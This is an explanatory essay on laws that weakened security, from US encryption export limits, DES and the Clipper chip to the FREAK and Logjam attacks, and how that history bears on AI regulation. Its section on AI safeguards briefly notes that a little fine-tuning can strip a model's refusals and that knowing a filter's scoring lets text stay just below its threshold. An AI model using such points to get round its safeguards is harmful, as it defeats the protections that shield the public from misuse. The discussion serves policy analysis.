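# Laws that weakened security, from encryption export limits to AI rules

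## How a law can make a protection weaker

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks, hospitals, phone networks and armies depend on it, and so do criminals and foreign spies, which is why governments have regulated it since the 1970s. Some rules capped the strength of encryption, and others required a way for police or intelligence services to get past it. Several of the resulting weaknesses were later open to people whom governments never meant to help.

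In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the think tank RAND, Vermeer (2024) calls the American part of this history a cautionary tale and advises care in applying the same model to AI. Governments have since begun writing rules that require AI developers to keep records, mark AI-made content, or disclose how their systems work. Such rules might weaken the measures that keep AI systems from doing harm. The history of encryption law is only a partial guide to that risk, because encryption and AI safeguards work differently.

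### Keys and the cost of guessing them

A cipher consists of a procedure, which a computer carries out, and a key, a secret number that the procedure uses. Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, compare a cipher to the combination lock on a safe. A burglar who cannot hear or feel the workings of a good lock has to try combinations until one opens the door. Cryptographers call trying a cipher's keys in this way brute force.

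The key length, counted in bits, determines how long brute force takes. A bit is a 0 or a 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, and each added bit doubles the number. At a billion keys a second, a machine would take a little over 18 minutes to try all 2^40 values of a 40-bit key, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key would take 65,536 times as long, or about 2.3 years.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try all, at 1 billion a second | At 92 billion a second |
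|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 4 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2.3 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years | about 10^20 years |

On average, a search finds the right key halfway through, so the expected time is half of each figure. The last column uses the speed of a real machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built for less than $250,000. In July 1998 the machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys.

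Much poorer attackers had already broken 40-bit keys. Two French graduate students recovered one in a few days on their school's idle computers, at no cost. Blaze and colleagues calculated that a $400 circuit board could recover a key in five hours on average, for about eight cents a key over the life of the board. They recommended at least 75 bits for data in 1996, and 90 for data that had to stay secret for 20 years.

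Blaze and colleagues also pointed out that strong encryption with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than weak encryption with a 40-bit key. A manufacturer therefore saves almost nothing by choosing the short key, and a product that uses one usually does so for some other reason. A key of fixed length also gives less protection as computers get faster. If computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months, the rule of thumb that Blaze and colleagues used, then after 20 years an attacker with the same budget can break keys about 14 bits longer. A legal cap of 40 bits therefore allows less security every year, even if the law stays the same.

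These figures apply to ciphers in which both sides share one key. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers agree on a shared key over an open line, uses one key to scramble a message and a different one to unscramble it. Attackers can break it with mathematical shortcuts that are faster than trying every key, so it needs keys at least ten times as long. Export-grade encryption, the deliberately weak kind that companies could sell abroad, could therefore use a 40-bit shared key in one part of a product and a 512-bit public key in another, both of them weak.

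### Four kinds of rule

A strength limit caps how strong a protection may be. In 1996 the United States generally let companies export mass-market encryption software only with 40-bit keys. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, feared losing the ability to read them. Such a limit works as intended only if the authority can break the weakened cipher and others cannot, but at 40 bits others could break it too. By the 1996 estimates, an agency with $10 million of custom chips could read a message in five thousandths of a second, and the students could do it in a few days.

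An access mandate requires a second way into encrypted data, which can weaken the protection even if the cipher stays just as strong. One form is key escrow, in which someone keeps a copy of the keys, or a means to recover them, for the authorities. Supporters argue that a court can order the search of a house, while encryption without such a provision puts evidence beyond the reach of any warrant. But the second way in needs its own protection. A store of escrowed keys is worth more to a thief than any single key in it, and every user's security depends on the people and software that guard the store. Critics call such designs backdoors, meaning built-in ways around a protection that users do not know about or cannot refuse. Supporters often dispute the word, particularly where the law is public and a court supervises its use.

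American export rules combined limits on encryption strength with key escrow. As Vermeer describes them, a product could fail its security review because its encryption was too strong or because it made no provision for escrow. A company could therefore get permission to export stronger encryption by giving up sole control of the keys.

Retention rules, which are laws or court orders to keep records for a set time, can give an intruder more to steal because a company must keep data it might otherwise have deleted. They do this without changing the cipher or the key. For AI, there is also a safety argument for keeping logs. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes logs in its series *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* as a cheap and valuable way to find patterns of misuse that real-time checks miss. It also acknowledges that comprehensive logging raises serious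 privacy concerns.

A disclosure rule makes the owner of a system publish or hand over information about it. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both impose such rules on AI developers. Disclosure lets outsiders find faults and lets regulators check a company's promises, but attackers can read the same documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 experts, says it is too early to assess in detail how the new laws will affect actual risks.

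Some laws are of more than one kind. If a law requires AI companies to put a hidden mark in their output and to give the public a tool that checks for the mark, it requires a protection and also gives everyone a way to probe it.

### Tracing a weakness to a rule

Bad security is common without any help from legislators, so a flaw in a regulated product does not by itself count against the regulation. Three questions help to settle how much of the blame a rule deserves:

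- Did the rule require or reward the weaker design?
- Could people other than the intended authority exploit it?
- Would the weakness have been absent without the rule?

"Reward" belongs in the list because rules also shape products that they do not strictly govern. American export limits gave companies that wanted to sell one version everywhere a reason to make it the weak one, even though the limits never forbade strong encryption at home. Vermeer counts slower adoption of encryption inside the United States among the results.

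When a law shortens encryption keys, anyone with enough computers can exploit the weakness. If the law instead requires a company to give an authority access, who else can get in depends on how well the authority and the company secure that access, so the same legal text can be tolerable with one operator and disastrous with another.

The hardest thing to establish is usually what would have happened without the rule, because the effects of later decisions are hard to separate from those of the law. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force some web connections to use a weaker, leftover export mode. Princeton CITP's *FREAK Attack* (2015) traces the flaw to 1990s export law, but the mode had outlasted the law because some software still depended on it. A rule can be a necessary cause of a weakness even when the engineers who left the weakness in place are also partly responsible.

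The evidence of harm also differs between cases. Researchers showed that an attack on the export mode works, while investigators found that intruders had actually used a weakness in the wiretap systems that phone companies maintain for the police. Demonstrating an attack proves that a weakness exists but provides little evidence of how many people have used it. A lack of reported intrusions is also weak evidence of safety, at least for encryption, because someone who copies encrypted traffic and searches for the key on their own computer leaves no trace of the search with the victim.

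### Kerckhoffs's principle

How much a disclosure rule weakens a system depends on which part of the system has to stay secret. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He applied this to the tables, codebooks and devices, and expressly excluded the key. An army has to give its equipment to many people, and the enemy might capture a set in any battle. The third requirement is that correspondents can change the key at will. An army can change a key far more easily than it can replace every codebook, although Kerckhoffs warned against relying on key changes in the confusion of a long campaign.

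He also rejected the view that a field cipher need only hold out for three or four hours because orders soon go out of date. He replied that some messages matter for longer, and that once the enemy has solved one message, they can read every other message sent under the same key. The same argument applies to legal limits on encryption strength.

Cryptographers now treat the second requirement as basic. The mathematician Claude Shannon expressed it as "the enemy knows the system being used". Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that hiding a design helps a little, because an attacker must first work out what it is, but they object to relying on it. Hiding a flaw does not remove it, and prevents people who would have reported it from finding it.

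Publishing the design of a good cipher does it no real damage. Strength limits are more dangerous because they shorten the key, as are access mandates, which give someone else a copy of it. A retention rule doesn't change the key but increases the amount of data the key protects.

### AI safeguards and the missing key

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines misuse safeguards as technical measures developers use to prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions from a model. Here, the term "AI safeguard" also covers measures that detect harmful use and measures that protect the model itself.

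Some safeguards change what a model learns. Data filtering removes dangerous material from its training text. Refusal training uses examples and ratings to make the model decline harmful requests. Unlearning tries to suppress a particular dangerous ability after the main training.

Other safeguards surround the model. Content filters, often AI models themselves, screen what users type and what the model returns. Misuse monitoring checks users' activity for signs of abuse, so that the developer can close an account or alert the authorities. Access controls determine who may use which capabilities. Watermarks are hidden signals in text, images or sound that let a detector recognise AI-made content. Developers also guard the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards.

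A few of these measures rely on a secret that the owner can choose at random and replace. Access controls use passwords and similar credentials, developers can encrypt stored weights, and some watermarks use a secret key to place the signal. Refusal training has no such secret. It teaches the model a tendency from examples, which may not cover a request in unfamiliar wording or an uncommon language. Nobody can count the possible requests the way they can count possible keys, and developers have no equivalent of adding one bit to a key, which doubles the work of guessing it.

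Testers measure how much effort it takes to get past an AI system's safeguards. The AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but for certain kinds of malicious request, it found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to get past the safeguards of two models released six months apart. FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably defeat the safeguards of four leading models, and the costs differed by more than a hundredfold. These differences are large for AI, but adding seven bits to a cipher's key makes trying every key 128 times as much work.

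Kerckhoffs's principle applies only partly to such safeguards. If a filter blocks whatever scores above a threshold, a person who knows exactly how it scores can write text that stays just below. Hall and colleagues discuss the general problem that people game a measure once they know decisions depend on it, and they know of no good analogue in security research. They still favour openness. They think experience in computer security suggests that an active community of outside testers makes a product sturdier, and that the testers will not go away if developers ignore them. Whether openness does more good than harm probably depends on what is disclosed, because a summary of test results helps an attacker much less than a filter's exact scoring rule.

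A closed model's protection depends on keeping its weights secret, much as encryption depends on keeping a key secret. The owner of a stolen key can issue a new one, but nobody can recall leaked weights, so if a rule puts a closed model's weights in more hands and one copy leaks, repealing the rule will not undo the leak. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a little further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens of them, can undo a model's refusals. Some developers publish their weights, which lets others study and adapt the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that the documentation of such models rarely reports any measures against tampering.

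## Export limits and key escrow in the United States, 1976 to 2000

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which set technical standards for the US government, invited developers to submit a cipher for the government's unclassified data. Banks had a similar need. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, recalls that a banking customer had asked IBM to protect the messages between cash machines and a central computer. Without protection, a thief who tapped the line could copy the message that released the money and resend it repeatedly. IBM submitted the cipher that its team, including Coppersmith, had designed for this purpose, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. It had a 56-bit key, and people argued for the next two decades about why the key was not longer.

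### The 56-bit compromise

The bureau asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help judge the entries. According to a declassified internal history by the NSA, the agency was divided over whether to get involved. A good public cipher could protect foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was collecting information from the phone calls of the US government and its defence contractors on a large scale, which was a reason to improve encryption at home. The agency decided to help, and then considered how to limit the damage to its own eavesdropping. Ideally, the cipher would resist every attack except a massive brute-force search, which only a very wealthy attacker could afford.

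The NSA therefore worked with IBM to block attacks faster than trying every key, but it also pressed the company to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56 bits. Trying every 56-bit key takes 256 times as much work as trying every 48-bit key, and 1/256 of the work needed for 64-bit keys.

The NSA helped to strengthen the S-boxes in DES, which are lookup tables. DES scrambles a message in blocks of 64 bits over 16 rounds, and in each round eight S-boxes each take in six bits and put out four. The rest of the cipher is linear, so without the S-boxes an attacker could write it as simple equations and solve them for the key. The strength of DES therefore depends on what the tables contain.

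Coppersmith explains how the IBM team chose the contents of the tables to resist an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encrypted forms of two messages that differ in a known way and follows the difference from round to round. The cipher mixes the same key bits into both messages, so the key cancels out of the comparison. If a table tends to turn one input difference into one particular output difference, the attacker can predict the path through the rounds and work back to the key. The team filled the tables so that any given input difference led to the same output difference in at most eight of 32 cases. It also arranged the connections between rounds so that a difference had to pass through many tables, each of which lowered the attacker's odds. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who published the attack around 1990, estimated that it would need about 1.6 × 10^14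 messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted by the victim's own machine, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

IBM knew of the attack by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, it kept the design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. The cipher's tables went unexplained until Coppersmith published the rules in 1994. Outsiders also knew that the key had been shortened and that the NSA had been involved, so many suspected a trap door.

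The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in its *Unclassified Summary* (1978), cleared the NSA of tampering with the Data Encryption Standard (DES). It found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had helped only indirectly with the S-boxes, and that IBM had made all the decisions itself. The NSA's own history describes a larger role for the agency. According to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), an official who had served on one of the NSA's evaluation teams later said the goal had been to make the algorithm as strong as possible. That fits the agency's work on the S-boxes but is hard to reconcile with its push for a 48-bit key.

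Whether DES's 56-bit key was long enough depended on whether anyone could build a special machine to search for keys. At a workshop in 1976, the bureau's officials said that a search on their existing equipment would take 17,000 years. Most participants thought that someone could build a special machine in two to ten years, for $10 million to $12 million, and that it would finish a search in six months to ten years. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. Most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted thought DES would be more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

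DES stayed in use much longer than the NSA's evaluators had expected, Route Fifty reports, and they had made no provision for lengthening the key. In 1987 the agency proposed a more sophisticated cipher, but the banks had spent a good deal on DES equipment and asked it to leave the standard alone. The standard was 21 years old when the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine defeated it in 1998. By then, careful users could turn to triple-DES, which runs the cipher three times. Schneier's *The Legacy of DES* dates an academic proposal for it to 1985. With two independent keys, triple-DES raises a simple search from 2^56 trials to 2^112. The NSA was responsible for the short key, but the banks were partly to blame for relying on it for so long.

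### Encryption as a munition

Private companies could ignore DES, but the export rules were law. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a licence from the State Department to sell it abroad. Blaze (2011) notes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the same laws applied to rocket launchers. At home, Americans could make and use encryption of any strength.

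In January 1979, NSA director Bobby Inman made the case for controls in the first public speech by a head of the agency. He argued that the uncontrolled spread of cryptologic information posed "serious dangers to our broad national interests", and pointed out that the agency would hardly still exist if it never broke a code. Some people at the agency opposed even a public discussion because it might prompt Third World countries to buy better equipment.

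Inman first sought a law that would let a government board withhold sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years, with prison terms for offenders. The proposal made no progress in Congress. He then negotiated a voluntary scheme with universities, under which researchers could submit papers for review before publication. Martin Hellman, a leading critic of DES and co-inventor of public-key encryption, voted for the scheme. The reviewers asked for very few changes, according to the NSA's history. Research on ciphers therefore stayed largely open, though products that used them needed a licence.

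The line between research and products was hard to draw. In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked permission to export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing the computer code printed in its fifth part. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that the State Department let the book be exported freely but placed the disk under strict arms controls. Officials also treated posting software on the internet as an export. The Justice Department investigated Philip Zimmermann for three years because foreigners had obtained his email encryption program, PGP, even though it had been uploaded only to American sites.

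Export rules for commercial products depended mainly on key length. In 1994 officials counted any key longer than 40 bits as strong and refused most applications to export products that used one, though they were more lenient with products that protected financial data. RC2 and RC4, the software industry's usual ciphers at the time, accepted keys of different lengths, and companies could export them with 40-bit keys. Export products that used RSA, the best-known public-key system, typically had 512-bit RSA keys.

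An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. A 512-bit product has about 155 digits. Factoring it takes far more work than trying 2^40 keys, but the attacker also gains more, because they can then decrypt every shared key sent under that public key. In August 1999 an international team factored a number of this size after months of work on hundreds of computers.

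### Two editions of the same browser

Netscape's browser, which brought encryption to ordinary web users, came in two editions in the mid-1990s. The American edition could encrypt with a 128-bit key, but in the export edition only 40 bits of the key were secret. In an early version of Netscape's protocol, the export mode used the same 128-bit cipher and sent the other 88 bits of the key unencrypted. Kehl and colleagues found that Apple, Microsoft and Lotus also made separate foreign versions of their products, with the encryption weakened or removed.

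Like the French students' search, a contest in January 1997 showed publicly how little 40 bits protected. The company RSA Data Security had set it up for that purpose. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 university workstations. A casual snoop could not have run a search on that scale, but many universities and companies had enough computers to do it.

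The strength of somewhat longer keys was still in dispute. The report on key lengths by Blaze and colleagues was the work of seven experts who had met at the request of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members wanted to export their software (Blaze, *Report available*, 1996). A few months later, an unsigned four-page rebuttal was circulating in Congress, with the argument that "physical realities" made searching with many processors at once much slower and more expensive than the experts had estimated. In *NSA response to key length report* (1996), the experts wrote that they had been told the rebuttal came from the NSA, and that its reasoning seemed to concern parallel computing in general rather than key search. Key search is unusually easy to divide because each processor can test its own share of the keys without waiting for the others, and the 1998 machine showed that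 the experts had been right about this.

Kehl and colleagues explain that many companies could not afford to maintain two versions, so their American customers got the weak one too. The licensing process also gave officials influence over which ciphers companies used, because a cipher that was likely to win approval was a safer investment. The industry complained mainly about sales. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a research group, projected that the controls would cost between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The wide range shows how uncertain the forecast was. Vermeer finds some evidence of significant harm, as American companies lost customers to foreign competitors that had no such limits.

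### Lotus Notes and the missing 24 bits

Lotus, which IBM had bought in 1995, found a way to offer foreign customers keys longer than 40 bits. The export edition of its email and document system, Lotus Notes, encrypted data with a 64-bit key. The program encrypted 24 bits of each key with a public key whose private half the US government held, and attached the result to the data. The government could decrypt those 24 bits and search for only the remaining 40, while anyone else had to search for all 64.

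| Who is searching | Unknown bits | Possible keys | Time to try all, at 1 billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| Anyone else | 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years |

An outsider had to search almost 17 million times as many keys as the government did. A foreign customer was therefore much better protected against criminals or a rival company than with an ordinary 40-bit product. The government still had to search for each key it wanted, so reading everything took more work than it would have with complete keys.

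The same government key protected the 24 bits in every copy, so a thief who stole it would have reduced every foreign user's protection to 40 bits at once, including for old messages the thief had already collected. There is no public evidence that the key was stolen. Lotus had announced the arrangement, so whether it was a backdoor depends on the definition. Foreign customers could refuse it only by choosing another product.

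### The Clipper chip

Police worried about encryption on American phones, a different concern from the NSA's. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that sat between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. According to Blaze, who then worked for AT&T, the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative, and the government persuaded the company to switch by promising to buy many of the new devices at more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the DES version.

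On April 16, 1993, the White House announced a microchip called Clipper, which it presented as a way to give law-abiding people strong encryption without also helping criminals hide. Its use was voluntary, and companies could export products that contained it. Its cipher, Skipjack, had an 80-bit key, 24 bits longer than that of DES. The government invited a panel of outside experts to examine the secret design, and they estimated that it would be 36 years before breaking Skipjack became as cheap as breaking DES was then. The figure follows from the assumption that computing power doubles every 18 months, since each of the 24 extra bits requires one doubling.

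Government access depended on a 128-bit block of data that each chip sent at the start of a call, the Law Enforcement Access Field. It had three parts:

| Part of the field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's serial number | 32 bits | Tells the authorities whose escrowed key to ask for |
| Key for this call | 80 bits | Unlocks the conversation; itself encrypted with a key unique to the chip |
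| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip check that the field is genuine |

The chip encrypted the whole field again with a "family key" that all such chips shared. To listen in, an agency recorded the call, used the family key to decrypt the field and read the serial number, and presented its legal authority to two escrow agents, the Treasury Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the new name of the Bureau of Standards). Each agent held one share of the chip's own key, and the agency needed both shares to reconstruct it. The agency then used the chip's key to decrypt the key for the call, and used that to decrypt the call. Because the chip's key was split, a thief or a corrupt official at one agent could not read anything. But an agency that had obtained the chip's key for one call could use it for any other call from the same chip, so limiting a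 wiretap to the period a judge had approved depended on procedure.

All this worked only if users sent the field, so a chip would not decrypt a call until it had received one that passed the check. In 1994 Blaze tested how well this was enforced, using a computer card called Tessera, which contained a more advanced chip with the same escrow functions. The NSA had given him samples and agreed that he could publish his results. He found that the card rejected a field with even one altered bit, and also rejected fields from earlier sessions. But the receiving chip did not have the other chip's key or serial number, so it could not tell whether those parts of the field were right. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. Users could submit made-up fields to their own chip until one passed, which would take about that many tries. The other party's chip would then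 accept that field, but it would contain nothing the government could use.

The flaw let users escape government access while keeping the full strength of Skipjack, and it did not expose their messages to anyone. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* (June 2, 1994) quoted Blaze's own draft on this point, and also drew on it to say that a 28-minute delay made the trick impractical for phone calls. NIST said that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would choose something simpler, such as encrypting a message with another product first, and that the designers had known and accepted that a determined user could defeat the access feature. According to CyberWire Dispatch's *Jacking in from the SNAFU Port* (1994), AT&T said the finding concerned Tessera and had nothing to do with its phones, whose users could not get at the field. An unnamed NSA source told the newsletter that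 the paper was a major embarrassment but that there would be a fix.

In theory, a longer checksum would have been an easy fix. Another 32 bits would have raised the guessing time from 28 minutes to more than 200,000 years, although the field would no longer have fitted into 128 bits. NIST's point that there were simpler ways to evade the chip was harder to address, and it counted against the scheme as much as for it. If criminals could avoid the chip by encrypting their messages beforehand, it would mostly give the government access to the messages of people who had not tried to hide anything. At a hearing in 1994, Senator Patrick Leahy asked why any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys.

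Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's paper the final death blow for Clipper. Blaze thinks it may have hastened the end but that the chip would have failed anyway. The public had already turned against it. Only two of 320 comments that NIST received on the proposal in 1993 were favourable, and in a March 1994 poll, 80 percent of Americans opposed it. Clipper was also expensive because it needed a special chip from a single manufacturer, whereas ordinary software could by then encrypt at almost no extra cost. Only AT&T ever brought out a full product. Few people used the system, so the danger that had worried many critics most, a break-in at the escrow agents, was never really tested.

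### From key escrow to repeal

After Clipper, the government tried to get key escrow by relaxing the export rules for companies that agreed to it. Under proposals from 1994 onward, companies could export software with keys of up to 64 bits if certified private agents kept copies of the keys. The offer was attractive only because the export limits were so strict. Domestic law, by contrast, left phone customers free to encrypt, even under the 1994 act that required phone companies to make wiretaps possible.

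Congress had meanwhile asked for independent advice, which a 16-member National Research Council committee gave in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The committee acknowledged in the preface that widespread cryptography would damage intelligence gathering, as the government argued. But it concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages, and that no law should bar anyone from making, selling or using any form of encryption inside the United States. According to Tech Monitor, it opposed aggressive promotion of key escrow but supported pilot projects. It also found that the question could be debated reasonably without classified information.

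In 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, among them Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They asked what "key recovery", the government's newer name for key escrow, would require if police were to get access quickly, at any hour and without the user's knowledge. A company that keeps a spare key to its own files needs none of this. It can wait until morning, and it doesn't need a copy of the short-lived keys that protect a phone call, because it can call again. They concluded that a system for the police would be enormously complex and beyond the field's experience, and that systems with key recovery are inherently less secure and more costly than similar ones without it. They based their argument on how many people and machines would have to handle the keys without a mistake. They did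 not test a working system, since nobody had built one on that scale.

The policy also needed other countries to take part, because customers could otherwise buy from foreign companies that kept no keys. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development declined to recommend key recovery, and the European Commission rejected the American proposals, saying they threatened privacy and growth and would probably not work.

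The United States loosened its export rules in steps. In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with possible military uses. Officials then allowed exports with longer keys, at first mainly for companies that cooperated on key recovery, and later dropped that condition. Court challenges added to the pressure. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student who wanted to publish a cipher he had written, argued that computer code was speech and that requiring a licence for it was unconstitutional. Rulings in his case and two similar ones were mixed. In September 1999 the White House announced it would remove nearly all restrictions on retail encryption products, whatever their key length. The Commerce Department put the change into effect in January 2000, but kept a one-time technical review and the bans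 on sales to countries the government accused of supporting terrorism.

### What the limits did for intelligence

Nobody outside the government can say how much foreign traffic the NSA read because of the export limits, and the agency has released only a heavily redacted version of its own history. Vermeer judges that the limits very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users, who may have worried the agency most, could still get it. DES spread despite the controls. According to the NSA's history, it was the most widely used cipher in the world by the early 1990s, and a study in March 1994 counted some 1,952 products in 33 countries.

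The limits may still have succeeded on the government's own terms. Officials mainly wanted to delay strong encryption, and most people use whatever protection comes with their software. If a foreign ministry ran an American program with 40-bit keys for five years because nobody there thought about it, the agency could read its messages for those five years. The Economic Strategy Institute concluded in 1998 that the controls had "no discernible impact on national security", but an outside institute would not have been able to see successes of this kind.

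By 2010, after the repeal, the collapse of police wiretapping that officials had feared in 1993 had not happened. Blaze cites a federal report for that year in which investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it did not stop them from getting the evidence in any of the six. He explains that messages are usually readable somewhere on a computer at either end, and that investigators had learned to look there. The figures do not cover foreign intelligence, and they may miss cases in which the police expected encryption and never asked for a wiretap.

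By then American companies had been free to export strong encryption for a decade, but much of their software could still use the old 40-bit and 512-bit modes.

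## Expired export limits and the web attacks of 2015 and 2016

In March 2015, fifteen years after the United States dropped most of its limits on exporting encryption, researchers showed that they could impersonate the NSA's public website by breaking a 512-bit key. Their attack, FREAK, was the first of three within a year to exploit the export-grade encryption that many servers still supported. Logjam followed in May 2015 and DROWN in March 2016. FREAK exploited short RSA keys, Logjam short keys in a different public-key method, and DROWN 40-bit shared keys. Each attack also required another flaw unrelated to key length.

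### How a browser and a server agree on encryption

Before a browser loads a secure web page, it negotiates with the server in an exchange called a handshake. Netscape designed the protocol for this in the 1990s and called it SSL; later versions are called TLS. The browser lists the combinations of ciphers and key-exchange methods it supports. The server picks one and sends its certificate, which links the site's name to its public key and is signed by a company that browsers trust. The two sides then use public-key methods to agree on a secret, from which they derive the keys for the rest of the connection.

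This negotiation allowed one server to work with both editions of Netscape's browser, as long as the server supported the weak export options alongside the strong ones. In theory, American users lost no security, because the browser and server would choose the strongest option they shared.

Someone who controls the network between the browser and the server can try to change the browser's list on the way, so that the two use weaker protection than both support. This is called a downgrade attack. To detect it, SSL 3.0 and TLS make each side end the handshake by sending a check value, calculated with the new keys from all the messages it has sent and received. If someone has altered the list, the values do not match and the connection fails. But this defence worked only as long as nobody could break the weakest option before the handshake ended, because an attacker who broke the weak key in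 time could also forge the check value.

### Why servers kept the weak options

Export editions of browsers remained in use after the rules changed in 2000, and a server that dropped the export options would have shut out their users. Adrian recalled in a 2016 conference talk, *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, that the conventional wisdom was for servers to support every cipher for compatibility. Many mail server operators also assumed that obsolete encryption was better than none, because two mail servers that cannot agree on encryption usually send the message unencrypted.

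The people who wrote standards and software also kept supporting the export options. TLS 1.0, released in 1999, the year the White House announced the repeal, included export modes. The next version, TLS 1.1, deprecated them, but the main software packages still contained the code. In 2005, the developers of Apache, a widely used web server program, added a new built-in number for export-grade connections, five years after companies stopped needing it.

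Most specialists thought this was harmless, for three reasons that FREAK showed were wrong. The cryptographer Matthew Green listed them in Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015): modern browsers no longer offered export options, almost no servers were thought to accept them, and an attacker would have to break a new key for every connection, which would take too much work to be worthwhile.

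### FREAK

The researchers who discovered FREAK were looking for a more general kind of mistake. TLS allows many handshakes, each with its own sequence of messages, and a program that supports several must keep their sequences separate. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that sent TLS programs messages in orders that the standard forbids. The tool sometimes left out a message, repeated one, or switched from one kind of handshake to another. A correct program should have ended the connection, but several continued.

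One of the mistakes was that some browsers accepted export-mode keys they had not asked for. In an ordinary RSA handshake, the browser encrypts a secret with the public key from the server's certificate. In export mode, the server sent a second key of only 512 bits, signed with its long-term key. Browsers with the bug used this short key in place of the long one even when they had asked for ordinary RSA. An attacker on the network could therefore force an export-grade connection on a browser that had never offered one.

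The attacker still had to factor the short key, which had taken months in 1999. In 2015 Nadia Heninger of the University of Pennsylvania did it in about 7.5 hours on computers rented from Amazon, for $104 per key. No browser would wait that long, but many servers reused their export keys. Because creating RSA keys takes computing time, these servers created one export key when they started and used it until they restarted, often days later. An attacker could factor that key once and then use it against every visitor with a vulnerable browser.

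The vulnerable programs included Internet Explorer, Safari, Android's built-in browser and some editions of Chrome and Opera. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) listed Firefox and Chrome for Windows as safe, but warned that some antivirus programs put their users at risk by intercepting secure connections. On a University of Michigan test page, about 18% of 1.2 million page loads came from vulnerable browsers. Adrian cautioned that the sample was biased and that browser makers were already releasing fixes. About 7% of the vulnerable visitors appeared to be using Firefox, probably because software was intercepting their connections.

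The number of servers that accepted export RSA was more surprising. In the Michigan scans, 36.7% of the secure web servers whose certificates browsers trusted accepted it. Most of these belonged to content delivery networks, companies such as Akamai that deliver web pages for other organisations. The vulnerable sites included those of the White House and the US tax service, and the page where the public could send tips to the FBI. The NSA's site ran on Akamai's machines, but Princeton CITP pointed out that the agency does not use it to distribute state secrets. An attacker could have used FREAK to show visitors a false version of the site, but not to get into the agency's own systems.

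### Logjam

Many secure connections use the Diffie-Hellman method instead of RSA to agree on a secret. The server chooses a large prime number *p* and a second number *g*, both of which can be public. It also picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder of *g*^*a* after division by *p*. The browser picks a secret number *b* and sends the remainder of *g*^*b*. Each side uses its own secret number and the remainder it received to calculate the remainder of *g*^(*ab*), which becomes their shared secret. An eavesdropper who sees both messages would have to work out *a* or *b* from them. This is called the discrete logarithm problem, and it gets much harder as the prime gets longer. Export mode limited the prime to 512 bits.

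Unlike FREAK, which depended on browsers that broke the standard, Logjam could work against a browser that followed it exactly. The server signs its chosen prime, but the signature does not cover the kind of connection the prime is for, and the message looks the same in export mode as in ordinary mode. A browser that receives a 512-bit prime therefore cannot tell whether the server chose it for an ordinary connection or whether an attacker posing as the browser asked for export mode. The browser can defend itself only by refusing all short primes. In early 2015 Internet Explorer, Chrome, Firefox and Opera all accepted 512-bit primes, and Safari accepted primes as short as 16 bits.

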